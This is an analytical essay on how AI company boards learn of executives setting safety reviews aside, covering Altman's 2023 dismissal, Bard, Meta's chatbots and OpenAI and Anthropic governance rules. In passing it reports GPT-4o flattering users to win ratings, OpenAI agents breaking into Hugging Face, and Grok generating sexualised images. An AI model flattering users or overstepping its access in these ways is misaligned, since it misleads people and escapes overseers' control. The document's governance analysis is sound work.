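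Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited because he did not think it feasible until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells an independent board less than a friendly one. Sutskever's testimony suggests that other officers may tell an independent board more because they expect it to act, an effect the model leaves out. The directors on the earlier, friendlier board may therefore have missed a year of warnings.

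An officer who supplies directors with information can also try to change who sits on the board. In October 2023 Toner, a director, published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

### The dismissal and its reversal

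On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In a public statement, they accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Employees reading it could not know about the test in India or the enhancements, or judge whether such things justified dismissing him.

Murati, whom the board made interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification of Altman's removal. She had supplied much of their evidence, but she wanted Altman to stay, as Khaleej Times reported, and she feared that the company would fall apart. She testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related". If the directors took her information as a promise to support his removal, they were wrong, because an officer can tell directors that the chief executive misinforms people and still oppose removing him.

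Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman could speak to staff directly. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees and describing the dismissal as "an evil coup". At a meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think they had arisen.

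The directors briefly looked for alternatives, and over that weekend they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea. He believed it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal days earlier. The board reversed its decision. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

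Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. A slower process might have produced a better-documented case, but it would also have given Altman more time to find out. A detailed public statement might not have won over the staff, many of whom had shares in the company and therefore a financial reason to want stability. The statement would probably also have exposed Murati as a source.

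The directors had used their strongest power, removing the chief executive, and the decision was reversed within a week. Three of the four directors who made it lost their seats. Employees with concerns about a later chief executive, and directors deciding how to respond to them, would almost certainly know about this precedent. Campbell also testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

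### Altman's and OpenAI's replies

Peters noted that when The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors were better placed to answer. He called The New Yorker's investigation "incendiary" but acknowledged "a bunch of mistakes", according to the University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman*. That admission is general, so it would be wrong to read it as a concession about any of the four episodes.

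OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had sued because he had failed to get his way with the company, and they called the case an attempt to harm a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI. Musk's motives are a good reason to be cautious about how his lawyers presented the evidence, but they have little bearing on whether Murati's account is accurate, because she was describing events from before he sued.

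Eddy replied more directly in her questions to Sutskever, asking whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman and whether Altman had opposed the review at all. Her questions hint at a more innocent explanation, that Altman and Kwon had a muddled conversation and nobody tried to keep the model from the DSB. A lawyer's questions are not evidence that this happened, but they show what someone would need to ask Kwon.

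After Altman returned, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Taylor, by then the board's chair, said in 2024 that the review found the former directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Warren and Trahan's letter, however, quotes a report that the dismissal rested partly on concerns about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences.

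Taylor's statement is compatible with all four episodes, because directors can dismiss a chief executive for being unreliable about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The statement concerns the directors' reasons and does not establish whether the DSB approved one enhancement or three.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging the review itself. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, who had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but felt too removed from the process to assess it. Farrow and Marantz, in passages quoted by thezvi, describe employees who were shocked that so little became public. Altman told the reporters he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this an outright lie. Some directors told the reporters that continuing questions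 about the report might require another investigation. If Altman's critics are right, some of the new directors, like the old ones, depended on others to tell them what a review had found.

### An expert's opinion and its premise

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits are usually governed. Steven Molo, one of the lawyers, asked him to assume certain facts that Molo expected to prove and give his opinion of them. One assumption was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

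Schizer testified that, on those facts, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. Paid experts are normal in American trials, but the side that pays chooses the expert and supplies the assumptions.

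The first half of Molo's assumption, that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review, conflicts with Murati's testimony that she made sure the model went through the DSB. Musk's side could not rely on her testimony about the false statement and ignore her account of what happened next, unless it had other evidence that the review never took place.

Schizer's reasoning about misreporting still holds even if the model was eventually reviewed. He thought that a safe outcome would not excuse the conduct and that directors need reliable information in any case. But his opinion cannot show that Altman made a false statement or knew it was false. On cross-examination, a lawyer for Microsoft pressed Schizer on his lack of knowledge about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need it to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. That seems right, although such knowledge would matter for judging whether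 a skipped review was dangerous.

### The witnesses and the verdict

Almost everyone who testified about these events had something to gain or defend. Murati and Sutskever each run a competing AI company, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision to dismiss Altman. Sutskever also had a reason to protect OpenAI. He still held a financial stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He stood to lose money if his testimony damaged OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible but doesn't make his second-hand knowledge more reliable.

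Memory is another problem, because the witnesses testified two or three years after the events and Sutskever often could not remember who had said what. Press reports also contain mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, while Khaleej Times says she was describing Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better.

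The evidence is strongest for the ChatGPT launch, where two directors agree about what the board knew. Microsoft's reversal supports the claim that the test in India took place, but the account of how McCauley heard about it comes from magazine reporting. The account of Murati's conversation with Altman rests on her sworn testimony, and Altman's state of mind remains uncertain. The evidence about the enhancements is mainly journalism, though the documents Toner requested could settle the question quickly if OpenAI published them.

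The verdict did not resolve these questions. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's shift from a charitable mission towards profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that on 18 May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. In closing, Eddy argued that no evidence showed that Musk had restricted his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

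Molo used the 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's credibility, but the jury did not need to decide whether Altman had told the truth about a safety review. Jurors can believe everything Murati said about the DSB and still reject a claim like Musk's because nobody made an enforceable promise or because the plaintiff sued too late.

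## Other reported cases of executives setting safety review aside

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is about whether Altman told Murati the truth. Most other reported cases, at Google, Meta and OpenAI, are simpler. Staff or advisers objected to a product, and someone senior went ahead anyway, often within the company's rules. It is harder to tell how accurately the objections reached the decision-makers, and whether any board member heard of them.

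### Managers between reviewers and decision-makers

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended blocking the release of the chatbot Bard because they thought it produced dangerous or false statements, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). They worked under Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the dangers. Google opened Bard to some users later that month, on 21 March.

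Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the expanded list to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch. In a Times article reprinted by Communications Today, she also said that the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. Google said it had limited the release because of those debates.

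Both accounts could be largely true, since Gennai could have added risks to the document and still removed the recommendation. Gennai's replies defend the change more than they deny it. If the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to block Bard, the leaders overruled them. If the leaders saw only a list of risks, they could not have overruled advice they never received, and Gennai's edit was closer to misreporting. Comparing the two versions of the document would probably settle this. Gennai's account mentions the senior leaders but not Alphabet's directors.

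Google had also been relaxing its standards. Its leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Gennai told her group that a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for a launch. Child safety still required 100 per cent. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in areas such as biometrics and Google's cloud business. If Bard's review was voluntary, setting it aside was not strictly an override.

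At Meta, staff had trouble confirming what the chief executive had decided, according to internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained for a lawsuit and that became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

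Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused Torrez of cherry-picking. He said the documents clearly showed Mark Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create under-age characters for romance. A message from February 2024 supports Stone's account, so Zuckerberg seems to have sided with his safety staff on Sinha's specific objection. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", and two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. In those two decisions, he appears to have overruled staff, which he had the authority to do.

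Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that Torrez cited, and some of the staff were relying on what other managers told them he had decided. Murati could check Altman's claim with the general counsel, but an employee who doubted a "Mark decision" would have had to question the chief executive or accuse a more senior manager of lying. A jury later found that Meta's platform had violated consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026), but that verdict does not by itself establish who decided what about the chatbots.

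### Advisers who could not block a launch

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal tests generally looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. OpenAI launched the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

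The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The testers' impressions could not block a launch, so OpenAI overruled them without breaking its own rules.

OpenAI preferred the results of a trial with users to its testers' judgment. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial's results included the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in the trial, a problem that did not affect the testers' judgment.

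OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be right if the concern never made it from the channel into the formal test results, in which case a director who asked for those results would not have found it there.

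Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not identify who made the final decision. OpenAI's post uses "we" throughout and does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which by then could delay a release. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it may not have seemed worth bringing to directors. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

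OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being also lacked the power to block anything. Its role is to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Hours after the company introduced the council in October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had no warning, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

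When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have gained access. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead regardless.

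An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the Journal's reporting by describing the content as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This description gives some idea of how explicit the feature would be, but little information about dependence or age checks.

OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, before launching it, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). It is difficult to say how much the council influenced the decision, because its unanimous vote did not change the plan in January, and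 by March OpenAI also had technical problems, other priorities and unhappy investors.

### Launch dates that came before the tests

An executive can also weaken a review by leaving very little time for it. In 2024, OpenAI's leadership set a May launch date for the original GPT-4o, and members of the safety team felt pressure to fit new tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites a Washington Post report based on three sources. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said.

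OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the testing team said the team had completed every test, but that the compressed schedule was "just not the best way to do it".

On that account, executives did not override the reviewers, because the required tests took place and no reviewer is known to have advised against release. But once executives have fixed a date and planned the party, reviewers are under pressure to find any reason to stop within a week, which is too short for a test that needs a month. If a director had asked whether the team had completed every test, the team could truthfully have said yes. To spot the problem, the director would have had to ask when the tests began and who chose the launch date.

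Two years later, OpenAI employees got a similar response to a different concern. Months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols afterward.

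Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said OpenAI took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had since slowed some development. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it discloses in the article.)

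These emails were warnings from individuals, not the findings of a required review, so "override" is probably the wrong word. But the danger arose during testing, a stage that a release board can easily miss because there is no finished model yet to approve or refuse.

### Companies with little review to override

It is unclear whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had any formal review for an executive to set aside. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said those teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

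In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from late December, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk and xAI did not respond to reporters' detailed questions. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

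If xAI required no review, ignoring the safety teams' warnings was not an override. Counting overrides therefore makes companies with weak rules look better than they are, because a developer with no release board has none to bypass.

The evidence about Anthropic is even weaker. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, but a fear about a future decision is not evidence of an override. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent delay in training to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

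Some of Mills's sources described a debate over whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would avoid the risks of a public release, but a board that reviews only releases would not review them.

### The five product decisions compared

The table covers the five decisions about particular products. Time to discovery is the time until the public learned of the objection or, for the 2024 launch, of the rushed testing. Nobody in these accounts describes telling a board of directors, but the directors may have known, perhaps before the public did.

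| Case | Kind of override | Reviewers' formal power | Route of discovery | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Overruling, or misreporting if the senior leaders never saw the recommendation | Advice on risks; Gennai says they had no say on release | Employees spoke to reporters | About three weeks after release |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | None clearly; rushed testing | Ran the tests; leadership set the launch date | Employees spoke to reporters | Within months of release |
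| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Overruling | Advice only | OpenAI's own account, after users complained | One week after release |
| Meta's chatbots, 2024 | Overruling, on second-hand evidence | Advice only, as far as the messages show | Documents from a lawsuit | Nearly two years after the decisions |
| OpenAI's adult mode, 2026 | Planned overruling, never carried out | Advice only | Press report | About two months after the council objected |

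The quickest discovery followed a failure that millions of users could see. If they had liked the flattery, the testers' objection might still be unknown outside OpenAI. The slowest discovery required a state attorney general with the legal power to demand internal messages.

### Why these cases give no rate

Most of the cases in the table are overrulings, and none is clearly a bypass. That may only reflect which overrides people talk about. Reviewers who are overruled know what happened and may resent it, but if an executive successfully bypasses them, they may not know there was anything to review.

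Suppose, with invented figures, that executives at several companies overruled reviewers 40 times and bypassed them 40 times, and that half of the overrulings but only one in 20 of the bypasses became public. A count of published cases would find 20 overrulings and two bypasses, making overruling look ten times as common when the two were equally frequent.

The times to discovery are too short for a similar reason, because the reported cases include only overrides that have already been discovered. If an executive overrode a review in January 2026 and the facts took as long to emerge as they did in Meta's case, the public would learn of it around the end of 2027.

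The reported cases also leave out successful oversight. If directors learn of an override and quietly make the chief executive reverse it, their board has done its job, but the public never hears about it. These missing cases make boards look less effective than they are, while overrides that stayed secret have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the companies knows which group is larger. There is also no count of ordinary reviews to compare the reported cases with. Executives sometimes accept a warning, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns, but such decisions mostly make the news when people were already expecting the product.

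OpenAI accounts for three of the five rows. It may override its reviewers more often than its rivals do, but its overrides are also more likely to become public. It attracts more reporters than most AI developers, has many former employees willing to talk, and published its own account of the April 2025 mistake.

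## What company rules give boards on paper

In most of the reported cases, the executives who overruled their reviewers broke no clear rule, because the reviewers could only advise. Directors who want to check such decisions depend on other rules, mainly those that set who decides on a release, who hears about the decision and when, whether directors can reverse it, whether anyone has to report an override, and what staff and records the directors can use. OpenAI has rewritten its rules on these points several times since 2023. Its directors have gained power over releases, but the company promised them more information in its first framework than in the one that replaced it.

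### The reports OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared in December 2023, a few weeks after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. It made the chief executive, or someone he designated, the default decision-maker on every question, but the directors could reverse his decisions or order a different course. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assessed each case. Its chair forwarded the case to the chief executive, with proposed next steps and the reasons for them, and also had to share it with the directors.

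The Preparedness team, the staff who tested models for catastrophic risks, had to write a monthly report for the SAG, the executives and the directors. The report covered test results, evidence of misuse, forecasts and any new kinds of risk the team had noticed. OpenAI promised that directors would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask". Such a rule would have helped the previous board, which learned the truth about the GPT-4 enhancements only because Toner asked for the records. Directors could also request an independent audit of the test results, and executives had to consult them about appointments to the SAG.

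These rules would probably have let the board see when the SAG was overruled. If the SAG advised against a release and Altman went ahead, the directors would already have had the advice and could have compared it with what the company did. They would have found it harder to spot a release that bypassed the SAG, because the SAG would have had no recommendation to send, and the monthly report covered how dangerous the models were, not which of them customers were using. Executives could also change how often the report came out, as could the SAG's chair and the board.

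OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented scenarios, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a model heading for the "critical" level in cybersecurity. In both, the SAG accepts the evidence, the executives agree with the SAG, and the directors let the decision stand. Neither scenario covers a chief executive rejecting the SAG's advice, which is when directors would need the documents most.

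### What changed in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The members included Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Fortune, 2024), as well as senior employees such as the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, after which it would make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI said it would also consult outsiders, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency.

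This committee had plenty of expertise and direct access to people who knew the models. But a member who wanted to ask whether Altman had bypassed a review would have had to do so in front of Altman and people who worked for him. Sutskever had withheld his 2023 memo from Altman to avoid a similar situation.

Altman left the committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and regular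 contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.

Contact with staff gives the committee a source of information other than executives. Its usefulness depends on details that OpenAI left out, such as who picks the representatives and whether they ever meet the committee without an executive present. OpenAI's promise to brief the committee also covered only "major" releases. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle, might not have counted as one.

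That same month, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The powers to decide on a release and to reverse that decision did not change. But the appendix on decision-making contains no monthly report to directors, and the framework no longer commits OpenAI to sending them documents unasked or consulting them about the SAG's members. It replaces audits at the directors' request with outside evaluations, to be done if OpenAI decides that a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible".

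OpenAI attached a list of twelve key changes to the new version, including the removal of the "low" and "medium" risk levels and less emphasis on safety drills. The entry on governance describes the change as a clarification and does not mention directors, so someone who relied on the list would not have noticed the difference. The loss may have been small in practice, since OpenAI had promised the SSC regular reports seven months earlier, but that promise was in a blog post and did not specify who would write the reports.

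Under the 2025 framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to track reports, investigate them and correct what it finds. The rule does not name an investigator or require anyone to tell the directors. The SAG and the head of the safety organisation are responsible for overseeing adherence to the framework, so if the chief executive broke the rules, it would be up to his own appointees to object.

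If the chief executive openly overruled the SAG, that would not count as a violation, and nobody would have to report it. The SAG's written reasoning would record the decision, but the directors would have to know to ask for it. For major releases, OpenAI also publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not have to include the SAG's recommendation, so the public could read the chief executive's reasons without learning that his advisers had disagreed.

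### The attorneys general's terms

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by its nonprofit, now known as the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have tried to stop the change. They agreed not to object in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

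OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore stop a model that passes only because an executive changed the rules, without having to show that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework.

The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and until then OpenAI had publicly described the committee's power as a power to delay. If releases used to go ahead unless the committee objected, the contract may only preserve that arrangement rather than require the committee's approval. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general but does not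 have to publish it.

Some of the committee's powers are defined in another document that outsiders cannot read, a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, called on the company to release the consent. Without these texts, outsiders cannot tell whether an executive who released a model before the committee had answered would be breaking the contract.

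On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests. They therefore cannot cite lost profits as a reason not to halt a release. However, this duty applies to directors, and the Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to delegate release decisions to someone who is not a director.

Under the terms, the SSC's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He gets everything "regularly shared" with the PBC's directors, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. The nonprofit can use the PBC's employees, research and models free of charge where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

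On paper, then, an executive cannot simply refuse to let the committee talk to an engineer. But the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also a director of the PBC, and the attorneys general required only one more such director within a year. Altman sits on both boards. If he and Kolter disagreed about access to an engineer, the nonprofit's board would decide, and nearly all its members would also be responsible for the business.

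Directors with two roles must attend annual training on their separate duties. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the roles apart. The group pointed out that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve months, and investors might use that vote against directors who put the mission first. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the PBC's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which the group feared could bias the SSC towards speed. It still judged the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit could have overseen the business only through a minority shareholder's rights.

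Although the SSC has access to OpenAI's employees, the attorneys general did not require OpenAI to give it any full-time employees of its own. Not For Private Gain thought it unrealistic for part-time directors to oversee a company of thousands without them. The terms require the PBC to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but not an internal audit team to check releases and report to that committee.

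OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, so it cannot abolish the committee's power to halt a release without the attorney general knowing first. Bypassing the committee once would not formally change its authority, so it would not trigger notice. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for such meetings with the SSC or require anyone to report an override.

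### What the chair would not receive

The right to receive directors' papers may do little to guard against a bypass. Suppose that on a Monday, a chief executive phones an engineer and tells her to switch on a new model for customers in one country. He puts nothing in writing and does not tell the SAG. When the PBC's directors meet on Thursday, their papers cover sales, hiring and the test results for a different model. The SSC's chair has the same papers and attends the meeting, but nobody mentions the call. The company has kept its promise to give him everything it regularly shares with the directors, yet he does not know that the model is live.

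The chair's right to additional safety information makes no difference here, because it too covers only what someone has shared with the PBC's directors. If the uneasy engineer emails the general counsel to ask whether the model went through review, the email creates a written record, but the chair's right to board information does not cover it unless someone passes it to the PBC's board. If a director asks about the model and the chief executive falsely answers that the SAG approved it, the chair hears the same false answer as everyone else.

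The right to speak to employees is more useful, because the engineer could tell the chair about the call. But OpenAI has thousands of employees, and the chair would need a reason to pick her. Unlike Murati, the chair hasn't heard a claim he could check.

He could ask the staff who run the servers for a list of every model in use, and ask the SAG for a list of every model it has reviewed. Monday's model would be only on the first list. The nonprofit's right to the PBC's employees and operational support probably covers this request, but OpenAI does not have to produce the lists unless the committee asks for them. Comparing them would show him that a review was missing, but not who had ordered the release or what that person had told the engineer.

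### OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, so the chief executive keeps the final say. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, oversight of severe risks there. The framework does not describe what information those directors receive, apart from material changes to the framework itself. They presumably depend on the parent company for most of what they know.

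Under the same framework, OpenAI must write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. This record is useful to a director trying to reconstruct a decision. OpenAI must also reassess the framework every year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to comply with the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It does not have to send the written reasons or the correction plan to directors, and no clause requires anyone to tell directors about an override.

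Directors also appear to have less control over the rules themselves than OpenAI once suggested they would. In September 2024 the company planned an integrated safety framework for launches, "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 framework requires the committee to approve changes. OpenAI may have had a different document in mind in 2024, but only seeing changes still gives the committee less power than an approval requirement would.

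OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post in which the company promised a revised Preparedness Framework, also describes a new monitoring system for models in training. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

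This gives staff something the SAG lacks, because the activity is supposed to stop unless someone can show it is safe. But OpenAI did not say whether an executive can order a team to resume, and the post does not provide for sending the alerts to directors. An executive who cut a pause short would be overriding a safety procedure, and the directors might never hear about it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI determined this before updating its Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions on advancing a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the "may" seems to have applied to oversight by the Safety and Security Committee as well. The wording suggests that some of these decisions never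 reach the committee, although a blog post cannot remove the powers that the attorneys general secured for it.

It is also unclear who would write a monthly report if the directors wanted one again. The Preparedness team had that job in 2023, but Constantin described conflicting accounts of whether the team still exists. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, had joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He also attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. If he received a report, his unusual technical knowledge would make him much more likely than most directors to notice a gap in it.

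### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, took effect on 8 July 2026. It provides for Risk Reports and outside review of them, and sets rules for how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version, a Risk Report covers overall risk and marginal risk, which is roughly the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The report also gives the company's reasons for continuing development and release.

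According to GovAI, Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve when the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The trust is an independent body that elects most of the directors. By contrast, OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards after a rival's release do not include the directors' approval.

Anthropic's rule is a real constraint, but it covers only one kind of decision. An executive who wanted to avoid it could argue that the model's overall risk was acceptable regardless of what competitors had done. Someone would then have to examine the reasoning to decide whether that was true. Outside reviewers might do this if they saw the report early enough.

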